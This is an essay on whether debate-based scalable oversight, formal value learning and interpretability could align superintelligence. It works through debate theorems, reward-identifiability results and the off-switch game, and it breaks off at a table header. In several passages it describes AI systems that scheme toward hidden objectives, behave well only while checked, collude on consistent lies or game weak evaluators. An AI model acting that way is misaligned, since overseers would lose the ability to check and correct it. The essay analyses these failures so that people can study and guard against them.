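# Can scalable oversight, formal value learning and interpretability solve alignment before superintelligence arrives?

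## The question, the three research programmes and the hard part

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody can check. Patel (2026), introducing the interview *Paul Christiano*, describes an aligned system as one that does what people ask, the way they mean it. For current systems, much of this work is ordinary engineering. When developers notice that a model cheats on programming tests, they change the training and check again.

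Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built it. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives about a one-in-three chance that developers will build it within a year if they don't slow down, while others expect a much longer wait. Definitions vary. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) define ASI as AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including economic and military ones. They distinguish this from AI of human-level generality, which can do roughly what a person can do, but they expect the step between the two to be quick. They point out that programs for the board game Go went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest.

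The distinction matters for alignment because human researchers can still read and argue with the work of an AI that only matches them, but they probably can't do that with the work of an ASI.

The question is whether three research programmes could together align artificial superintelligence (ASI), and do so before it exists. Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Formal value learning tries to infer what people want, with mathematical guarantees. Interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

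### How developers train a model, and who does the judging

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a network of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides its development into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples. When the examples are text, the network predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make better predictions more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned much of what people write down, but it does not reliably follow instructions.

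Post-training makes the base model usable. Developers first train it further on chosen examples, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters typically compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers use those predictions to score the main model's outputs. Where a task has a checkable result, as in mathematics or programming, an automatic test can replace the raters.

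During pre-training, nobody has to judge the model's outputs, because the right answer is the next word of the text. Once developers want behaviour that no existing document supplies, a person or a system has to tell good outputs from bad ones. People also do a lot of judging besides scoring outputs. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike, a leader of alignment research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, mentions three jobs that depend on humans understanding what a model produces: making artificial training data, reading records of the model's behaviour, and working out whether any of it is improving.

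Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, used an example from Go to explain to 80,000 Hours in June 2026 what goes wrong when the judge is too weak. A Go program trained to beat one fixed, weak opponent soon picks up moves that work only against that opponent. Its win rate rises while its play gets worse, and a strong player will beat it easily. The same thing can happen with any scoring rule if a system is trained against it for long enough. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gave the reason to expect this kind of problem. The tasks that people can reliably evaluate do not get harder as AI gets better, so human feedback should start to fail at some point.

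Some tasks will reach that point well before others. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have a clear test of success, while fuzzy tasks have to be checked by judgement. People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down the rule they use. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgement of them is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research contains many such tasks.

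### A research plan that nobody can evaluate

Suppose a company asks its strongest model to plan the research that would make the next model safe. The model returns several hundred pages containing forty experiments, a few concepts no human researcher has used before, and an argument that the company can deploy the new system if the experiments come out a certain way. Reviewers can run the code and check the statistics, but they can't tell whether the new concepts are the right ones or whether forty good results would show that the system is safe. Testing the plan won't help much either, because the decisive test is to deploy a system that may be dangerous.

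Such a plan could be bad in two ways. The model might be scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Or the model might be honest but still produce a flawed plan, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss.

**Scalable oversight** would supply the training signal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes how the term's meaning has changed. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues used it to mean making good use of limited human supervision, but by 2022 Bowman and colleagues used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. The later meaning is the relevant one for ASI, and it covers any method by which a weaker supervisor gives reliable feedback to a stronger AI.

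One such method is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. A second AI would attack the research plan and the first would defend it. With luck, the debate would narrow several hundred pages to a single dispute, such as whether experiment 17 would have come out differently if the model had recognised that it was being tested. A human might be able to settle that dispute, and the verdict would become the reward. Another method, weak-to-strong generalization, trains the strong model directly on the reviewers' imperfect ratings, in the hope that it will learn what they were trying to judge and not their mistakes.

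**Formal value learning** would specify what an AI should aim for. Even a perfect judge needs a standard to judge by, and "safe" is too vague to optimise. Researchers in this programme represent what people want as a reward function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. They then ask what an AI could infer about that function from human behaviour or feedback, and under which assumptions the inference is sound. A recurring issue is identifiability, which is whether even unlimited data of the available kind could single out the right function. Suppose the company's reviewers have always rejected risky experiments. They may care about harm to the public or about the expense of failed experiments. Their past decisions fit both explanations, but a cheap, dangerous plan would be terrible if they care about harm and good if they care about expense. More decisions of the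 same kind would not show which explanation is right.

This programme looked more urgent before language models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes a 2019 debate in which the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun discussed whether AI could ever understand human values. The leading systems then learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. Pre-training on human text has since given models a fair grasp of what people value. This solves part of the problem, but a model can describe a value accurately without acting on it, and its description may not hold in cases the text never covered.

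**Interpretability** would provide a check that does not rely on behaviour. Researchers might train a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from a model's internal activity, and run it while the model writes the plan. If the activity matched what they had seen in known cases of deception, they would have grounds to reject the plan without understanding it. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, gives a reason to expect this to hold up better than watching what models do. A more capable model can fake good behaviour more convincingly during a test, but it is not clear that it gets any better at not thinking about the faking. The check is aimed at scheming, though, so it may not catch an honest mistake in the plan.

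AI companies divide the work somewhat differently. Irving told 80,000 Hours that their strategy combines training models to have a good character, some version of scalable oversight, and a lot of monitoring, some of it through interpretability. This list doesn't include formal value learning. Character training sets the target instead, but without formal guarantees.

### The hard part

The hard part of alignment is aligning systems whose actions and reasoning humans can no longer evaluate. Writing about the models of late 2025, Leike described the work up to then as alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read the outputs. Once they can't, Leike expects the work to feel more like raising the score on a test whose contents developers cannot inspect and whose results they only partly believe.

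Hubinger divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment, in Hubinger's usage, is the problem of overseeing systems smarter than the overseer. It is hard because developers lose ground truth. They can fix a problem and try again only when a person can look at the model's work and say for certain that something is wrong. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a model to behave well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check. In the running example, outer alignment fails if the reviewers reward a bad plan, and inner alignment fails if the model writes good plans only when the reviewers can tell whether a plan is good.

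Success on models weaker than their supervisors is limited evidence about either problem. As long as the checker is competent, a model that has learned to do its task well and one that has learned to satisfy whoever is checking produce the same outputs and earn the same scores. Their outputs differ only where the checker fails, and tests on weaker models leave those cases out. In a related distinction, Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, distinguishes safe inputs from "dangerous inputs", situations in which an AI could actually succeed in going rogue. A weak model meets few dangerous inputs, so its good conduct is mostly conduct on safe ones.

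Training also does not always generalise to new tasks. Irving worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022 that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team taught it to write poetry, it would write racist poems. Current models generalise better than that. It is unclear whether they would still generalise well once their abilities became superhuman, and Irving stresses that none of the existing data comes from beyond that point.

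Optimists reply that the transition can be gradual. Each model is only somewhat stronger than the last, so developers can use a trusted model to help align its successor and adjust as they go. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher whom Transformer interviewed, thinks alignment is much easier than expected because people can fail at it many times and learn from the failures. This is a serious argument, and it describes progress so far fairly well. But developers can learn from a failure only if they notice it, and the hard part begins when they can no longer reliably tell whether each step went well.

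Researchers can partly study the problem in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposes choosing tasks that specialists can do but that ordinary people and current AI systems each fail at when working alone. Non-specialists, who stand in for humanity facing ASI, then try to get good answers with the AI's help, and the specialists grade the results. Failure counts heavily against a method, but success is weaker evidence for it, because the test uses questions that somebody can already answer.

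### What would count as enough, and by when

We can ask whether these programmes could solve alignment given enough time, and whether they could do so before ASI arrives. The answers may differ, since a method might be sound but need thirty years of work. According to Transformer, Russell thinks safe and aligned AI is possible but that companies will not produce it without regulation, which amounts to a yes on the first question and a conditional no on the second. Even the first question is sharply disputed. In gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) of an August debate, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suspects that the task is beyond current human institutions, and Irving strongly disagrees.

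"Suffice" could mean at least three things.

- **A proof.** Someone shows mathematically that a training procedure yields a system that does what people intend. This is the most demanding reading, and the only one that could in principle cover systems of any strength. The result would still be only as good as its assumptions about the AI and the people supervising it.
- **A well-supported safety case**, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Bowkis and colleagues describe the wider goal as an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, one that shows low risk and is also calibrated, so that events given a 1% chance happen about one time in a hundred. How low the risk must be is a matter for society as much as for researchers. Russell says companies would have to make AI "millions of times safer" to match what people accept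 from nuclear reactors.
- **An AI trustworthy enough to finish the research.** Leike argues that humans need not align superintelligence themselves. They need a model as good as they are at alignment research, one they trust more than they trust themselves, and then it can do the rest.

The third reading requires the least from today's methods, and a lot of current planning depends on it. Christiano, for example, thinks no single existing approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and in Patel's summary, the hope is that AIs will work out the solution along the way. Leike is confident mainly because alignment researchers can follow the work of a human-level AI researcher in their own field. That seems right for the first such AI, but its successors will do the later work, and at some stage one of them will give researchers a plan like the one above. Hubinger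 supports automating the research but warns that aligning the AI researcher may itself require solving some of the hard problems.

Nobody can experiment on ASI, so all the evidence is indirect. A theorem can cover systems far stronger than any that exist, but only if they fit its assumptions. Controlled experiments can measure whether a method works on problems where somebody knows the right answer. Observing released models shows what training has produced, as far as observers can recognise it. Trials of automated alignment research can show how much of the work AI can already do, at least where developers can score it. Arguments about how the parts combine can reveal a gap that no test of a single part would, though they seldom establish how large it is. Forecasts bear only on how much time is left, and they are judgements about a kind of event that has never happened.

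## What theorems say about supervising a stronger system

Much of the theory of scalable oversight concerns debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which may or may not hold in a given setting.

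### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose Alice, an AI, reports the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, and step 700 is wrong. The human judge has time to check only one step. Bob, an equally capable AI, has done the same calculation and disputes the result. Alice must now state the value after step 512. She gives the right value and Bob accepts it, so the mistake must be in the second half. Her value after step 768 is wrong, so Bob rejects it, leaving 256 steps in dispute. After ten rounds, they agree on the value after step 699 and disagree about step 700. The judge checks that step, finds the mistake and rules for Bob.

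A calculation of a million steps would need only twenty rounds, because each round halves the number of steps left to search. If Alice gave a false value for step 512, Bob would point to the first half, and the search would end at a false step there. Bob can't win by attacking a correct calculation, since every step the judge might check is sound. Both do best by being right, and the judge never has to follow the whole calculation.

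Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to describe which questions a judge can answer with help from AI. They model the human judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square or the cube. This is a common rough standard for what a computer can feasibly do. Working alone, the judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If one AI proposes a solution and the judge only checks it, the class grows to NP, which includes enormous sudoku puzzles. With two competing AIs it grows to PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. Examples include perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves, and counting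 the exact number of primes below a limit too large for anyone to check each number in turn.

The 2018 theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal debate gives the right answer after a polynomial number of statements. The proof is short because every PSPACE question is equivalent to asking whether Alice has a winning strategy in a game where she and Bob take turns making statements and the judge then checks who won. The debate plays out this game, so under perfect play Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge can skip most of the transcript, because the number of places the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

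Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy. The proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power, which no trained model has.

Two related methods also break tasks down, but without an opponent. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, an AI answers those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the AI on the result so that it can handle harder questions. In theory, amplification can also answer any question in PSPACE. The main difference is that amplification relies on a person to think of the right subquestion, while debate gives an opponent a reason to find it. Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains AI helpers on tasks that people can evaluate, then uses the helpers to evaluate harder tasks. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) traces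 all three methods to the idea of using AI's growing abilities to amplify human judgement, and warns that many recursive methods share a weakness.

### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

In the calculation above, Bob could always tell which half held the error. Suppose instead that the question is whether a 600-digit number is prime, and that it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both AIs that the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice claims anyway that it is prime, divides the candidates for its smaller factor into ten ranges, and asserts that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ten assertions is false. To say which, Bob would have to factor the number, and RSA encryption relies on that being infeasible. Bob can pick a range at random, but Alice then splits it into ten smaller ranges. After six rounds, the chance that Bob has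 picked the range containing the factor every time is one in a million.

This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which the researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020. It had come up in debates between people about physics questions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that debaters will tend to drift towards such arguments. An honest debater can be in a similar position to Alice. A true claim may also rest on an argument too long for anyone to check in full, and a dishonest critic can insist that it contains a mistake somewhere. The judge may have no way to tell this from a case where the argument really is flawed. The research plan from the previous section, with its forty experiments and several hundred pages, would easily be long enough for this problem to arise.

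### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the problem by giving up the repeated splitting. They treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions, and count how many questions the judge must ask it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this work, describes the simplest version. Alice writes the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. Bob points to one step and says it is wrong. The judge checks that step, consulting human judgement at most once, and decides the debate by whether the step is correct.

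Under this protocol, an honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, on the order of T log T steps for a T-step solution, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. If the AI had drafted a contract, a human rater might read a few sentences, whether it ran to ten pages or a thousand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to human judges whose answers vary at random, and formalised that version in the proof-checking language Lean. Human judges take part only during training, and afterwards users rely on Alice's answer as long as Bob raises no objection.

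The drawback is that Alice has to write everything down. People could in principle retrace any computation an AI performs in steps small enough for them to judge, with only a polynomial slowdown, but even that can be too slow to be practical. If an AI solves a problem in a million steps by using shortcuts it learned in training, and the version people can follow takes the square of that, Alice has to write out a trillion steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows that if the debaters save effort by expanding only the shortcut in dispute, obfuscation returns, because Alice can hide a mistake among shortcuts that neither debater knows how to check.

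### Giving Bob an easier job

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol that still splits claims but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. She earns a reward proportional to Bob's error, but only if she got the direction right. In the last round, a human judges how far off Bob was.

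Suppose Alice defends a false claim with a hundred subclaims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which one. Bob can say that the main claim is almost certainly false and that each subclaim has a 1 per cent chance of being false. These estimates are consistent, and whichever subclaim Alice picks, Bob is probably off by only one percentage point. Alice therefore gets almost no reward for obfuscating.

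But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a true claim that needs all hundred subclaims, and an honest Alice would then also earn almost nothing. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that depend less on each subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this dependence with a number, ρ (rho). An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. For the argument that needs all hundred subclaims, ρ is 100. If the claim is instead that most studies support a certain drug, and two thirds of them do, ρ is only 4, because a quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority.

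An honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer each subclaim earns at least a known minimum on average, whatever Bob does. If Alice is dishonest, a Bob with only moderately more computation can limit Alice's average reward to roughly what Alice's share of right answers warrants. This second guarantee doesn't require stability. The judge will reject a true claim that has only unstable arguments, which makes the system less useful but doesn't make it accept false claims.

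The conditions are demanding, though. With ρ = 4 and a debate five levels deep, the theorem guarantees right answers on more than 95 per cent of questions only if Alice can answer every subclaim on all but two or three questions in a million, and the arguments are stable about as reliably. The bound on Bob's computation also grows very fast with the number of subclaims per round. Ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion, so Alice has to split each claim into only a few parts. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because its definition of stability did not work. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error, and the 2026 version contains the corrected proof.

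The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since simplified the protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob gives no probabilities. If Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors in single subclaims, Bob shows this and Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, weighted by how much the conclusion depends on each, and the debate continues there. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, but fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the papers she lists must then not support it, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of those. If Alice says that 50 of the 99 support the claim, an error about a single paper would reverse the conclusion, so Bob can object that the whole argument is too sensitive.

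With five levels, one run of this protocol has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, so the debaters have to repeat it a few thousand times to be confident of catching one. Checking every branch would take about 9.5 billion checks. The guarantee holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate's holds only on average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol using human judgement only as a black box needs on the order of ρᵈ judgements, where d is the number of levels, so no such protocol can do much better than this one.

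A second AI may be unnecessary for some robust arguments. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proves a guarantee for a checker who questions a single AI, provided the computation still comes out right when a small fraction of the human judgements in it is wrong. The number of judgements needed depends on that fraction and the error rate the checker will tolerate, not on the size of the computation. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tests a related protocol on 50 images of handwritten digits. On the largest problems, the checker did less work than a direct evaluation would take, but the AI did about 60 times as much. The problems were also simple enough that the checker could have estimated the answer by sampling, without an AI.

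### Whether a model could learn this from debate

These results describe debaters who already know how to debate well. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that debate is a way of training models, so theorists should ask whether a model can learn the right answers from it. Training may not find a winning strategy for the debater defending the truth, even if one exists.

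They also doubt that worst-case complexity captures what would make an AI stronger than people. Under the extended Church–Turing thesis, which is a conjecture, a standard or quantum computer can efficiently simulate any computing device that anyone could build. If so, even a superintelligent AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of the hardest NP problems, let alone those of PSPACE. When an AI appears to solve such cases, as AlphaFold does when it predicts protein shapes, it has probably learned regularities in the cases that nature produces. This argument seems largely right, and it makes the gap between P and PSPACE a poor model of the gap between people and ASI.

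In the model that Lechner and colleagues study, questions arrive one at a time. A Proposer gives an answer and argues for it, a Responder replies, and a judge delivers a verdict. At the start, the debaters know only a set of standards that the judge might be applying, and they never see the true answers. Success is measured by how many wrong answers the Proposer gives over time. For debaters who cooperate and use no randomness, the lowest limit they can guarantee on that number equals the debate learning dimension, which depends only on the set of possible judges. If the dimension is infinite, no such pair can guarantee that the mistakes will ever stop.

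Competing debaters can make far more mistakes than cooperating ones. In one example, two competitors who both follow sensible worst-case strategies may get half of all answers wrong indefinitely, while a cooperating pair makes at most one mistake. The judge's errors can also do more damage in debate than in ordinary online learning, where a few false labels lead to about as many extra mistakes. In some debate problems of dimension d, k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, so ten wrong verdicts at dimension 50 could lead to on the order of 500 wrong answers.

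Lechner and colleagues constructed these examples to show what can go wrong, so they don't establish that debates in ordinary language behave this way. I am also cautious about their suggestion that developers explore cooperative debaters, because their cooperating debaters both have the objective of minimising true mistakes. That comes close to assuming that the models are already aligned. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, but worried that the two might collude on lies that sound consistent.

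### From the theorem to a trained model

No trained model plays optimally. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to optimal play would still be trying to be honest, but admitted that this was "far from a solid argument". Later protocols require less of the debaters. In prover-estimator debate, Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice. The proof shows that a good Bob exists but gives no practical way to build one, because the construction uses the true answers at every stage, and getting those would take exponential computing power. Li and colleagues' protocol makes Bob's task easier still, because he only has to understand the argument's structure well enough to sample from it. An honest Alice must still find a stable argument and answer every part of it correctly.

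Human error is harder to get around. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. If judges share a bias, even a perfect debate will produce the biased answer. Irving worries about this especially in safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

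Zhang and colleagues study a reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes while checking an AI's claim. Extra checks make it less likely that a false claim gets through, but each one gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose the reviewer carries out each check correctly 95 per cent of the time and rejects the claim at the first failure. Even if the AI always answers well, a true claim is guaranteed only a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty checks. Using several independent reviewers could reduce these random mistakes, but it wouldn't remove a bias they all share.

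Whether a question breaks down into stable parts depends on the subject. Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the hope that the important questions fall into two groups: exact arguments, such as mathematical proofs, which a computer could check, and conclusions that rest on a lot of noisy evidence, which debate could handle. Alignment research doesn't fit this division neatly. A plan that is safe only if all forty experiments mean what the AI says they mean is extremely sensitive to a single error, while a plan with several independent safeguards, any one of which would prevent a disaster, is much less so. In either case, a human has to be able to answer the final question, which may not be possible if the plan depends on concepts no human researcher has used before.

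Training also has to reach the equilibrium that the theorem describes. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that would guarantee this. They warned that both debaters could learn to be honest and then gradually forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, so that one could start lying again and win for a while. Li and colleagues argue that training is more stable when honesty is the best strategy against every opponent, as it is in their protocol. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Each debater also has to come very close to the best reward available, within about two millionths on a scale from −1 to 1 in the example with ρ = 4 and five levels. Training is probably much too noisy for that. Developers could at least detect some failures, because Alice's average reward falls below a known threshold when the debaters can't support their claims.

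Even a debater at equilibrium might not be safe to deploy. The prover-estimator guarantee is an average over the training questions, so the remaining errors could fall on the questions that matter most. The theorem would also hold for a model that debated honestly in training while waiting for a chance to behave differently. Irving and colleagues never intended debate to solve these problems, and expected developers to need other methods as well.

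Ruling out a method also helps theorists. Researchers designed the later protocols after finding that obfuscated arguments made simple recursive debate inadequate. Li and colleagues similarly conclude from their own limit that further progress on debate requires relaxing the assumption that human judgement is a black box, since no protocol can do much better under it. They think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, as the strongest classical methods would require, but they leave open whether a weaker relaxation would be enough. Developers can already use the limit by rejecting any safety argument too sensitive for a practical debate to check and asking the AI for a less sensitive one.

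## What formal models of value learning have achieved

The debate theorems assume that human judgements are correct. Formal value learning addresses the earlier problem of how an AI could find out what people want when they can't write it down in full and often act against it.

### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They model the world as a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

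Suppose Carol's world has two states, the kitchen and the garden, and each turn she either stays where she is or moves. She always goes to the garden and stays there. Her discount factor is 0.9, so a reward loses a tenth of its value for every turn she has to wait. All of these reward functions explain what she does:

- She gets 1 point for every turn that ends in the garden.
- She gets 100 points for every such turn.
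- She gets 10 points for entering the garden and nothing for staying, and she loses 10 for leaving.
- She gets nothing whatever she does, so no behaviour is better than any other.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing a function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule of thumb excludes the last one, but it does not guarantee that the chosen function is Carol's.

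Much of this ambiguity is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that it matters only if the remaining candidates would lead to different decisions. The first three functions rank every possible way of behaving in the same order, so an AI that helps Carol move between these two rooms could use any of them. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the AI has to act somewhere new. If someone builds a library, Carol's past behaviour doesn't reveal whether she loves the garden or just dislikes the kitchen, so the AI can't tell whether she would be happy in the library.

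*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that more varied data can resolve the ambiguity when a person's choices are random in a particular, known way. It is enough to observe the person in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors. In the earlier example of reviewers whose reasons for rejecting risky experiments were unclear, a batch of cheap but dangerous proposals would be such an environment. Nobody has yet lived in the environments that would be informative for an AI that might transform society.

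### Telling goals from mistakes

So far Carol has acted in ways that serve her goals, but people often don't. A chess player who loses in ten moves may have played badly while trying to win, or may have skillfully lost on purpose.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed how general this problem is. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which covers everything that turns the person's wants into actions, including biases and lapses of attention. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Observing the person for longer doesn't help, since the result holds even if the AI can already predict everything the person will do.

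When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and found three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour that are about as short as any can be. In one, the person wants to do exactly what they do and always succeeds. In another, they want nothing and just happen to behave this way. In the last, they want to avoid everything they do and fail every time. Each needs only a description of the behaviour and a little extra code, while a sensible explanation is longer because it also has to specify which actions were mistakes. For every sensible explanation, there is also one of about the same length in which the person has the opposite goals and plans in a way that reliably defeats them.

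The simplicity argument is only partly formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable one. I still think the conclusion is right, but it leaves room for an AI to learn what people want if its designers add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about goals or planning that no observation could supply. Even asking people what they want depends on one, because what they say is also behaviour. An AI has to assume that remarks such as "I didn't mean to do that" are usually sincere. People make assumptions like this about each other all the time and largely agree on them, so the practical problem is to give an AI assumptions that are good enough.

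### How wrong the model of the human can be

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes either that people choose optimally or that they are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Neither assumption is true of people. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors in these models are harmless. Under the optimality model, none are. Under the Boltzmann model, an AI that misjudges how reliably a person picks the better action still learns the right ranking of all her options. If it gets the whole pattern of her mistakes wrong, it can still learn which behaviour is best for her, as long as she takes the best action more often than any other. A smoker who wants to quit but usually smokes anyway does not meet that condition.

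Neither model is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose Carol really gets 1 point for each turn in the garden and her discount factor is 0.91, but the AI assumes 0.9. Under the AI's assumption, her behaviour would fit perfectly with a reward function that gives her 901 points for entering the garden and deducts 99 for each further turn there and 1,000 for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.9, going in and staying is worth 901 points minus a discounted 891, or 10 in all. With her real discount factor, it is worth about −100, so an AI that planned for her with this reward function and the correct discount factor would keep her in the kitchen.

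Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead an AI to infer a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. The same holds for small errors about how actions change the world. In 2022 they had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct result.

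They also proved that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can be enough in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. For example, if Carol chooses the garden 50.1 per cent of the time, a slight measurement error can make it look as though she prefers the kitchen. That would matter little if she were almost indifferent, but she might care a great deal and choose carelessly, and we can't tell which from her choices alone.

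These are worst cases, so I would not conclude that inverse reinforcement learning usually fails. A learner that preferred small numbers would choose the reward function with 1 point per turn over the strange one with 901 and −1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some reward functions in advance could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one isn't ruled out too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a longer synthesis, cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of people led to large errors, but better models led to smaller ones. Still, the theorems remove the guarantee that was the main reason to expect the approach to work for systems that nobody can check.

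The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy is trying to rebuild such guarantees from the ground up through the learning-theoretic agenda. Standard theory assumes that an agent's hypotheses include the true world, which is impossible for an agent smaller than its world. Kosoy's alternative, infra-Bayesianism, has the agent consider sets of probability distributions and plan for the worst one in the set. Kosoy has also sketched how an AI might use this theory to identify a user and infer what the user wants. The agenda has produced theorems about learning in simplified decision problems, but no method that a company could use to train a language model.

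### Making the AI uncertain about its goal

In inverse reinforcement learning, the AI watches a person and then optimises what it has inferred. In an assistance game, the human and the AI act in a shared world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on. Fern and colleagues introduced a version in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed the idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates the underlying principles: the AI's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

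The AI then has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed the simplest case. An AI with a plan can carry it out at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the plan is good, acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it waits for a human who always decides correctly, the human stops the plan if it is bad, and the expected value rises to 0.7 × 10 = 7. The AI therefore has a 6-point incentive to leave its off switch alone. This incentive comes from pursuing the human's interests and doesn't require a built-in wish to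 obey. The table gives the expected value of each choice for four levels of confidence.

| Chance the plan is good, according to the AI | Act at once | Wait for a human who is always right | Wait for a human who errs 5% of the time | Wait for a human who guesses |
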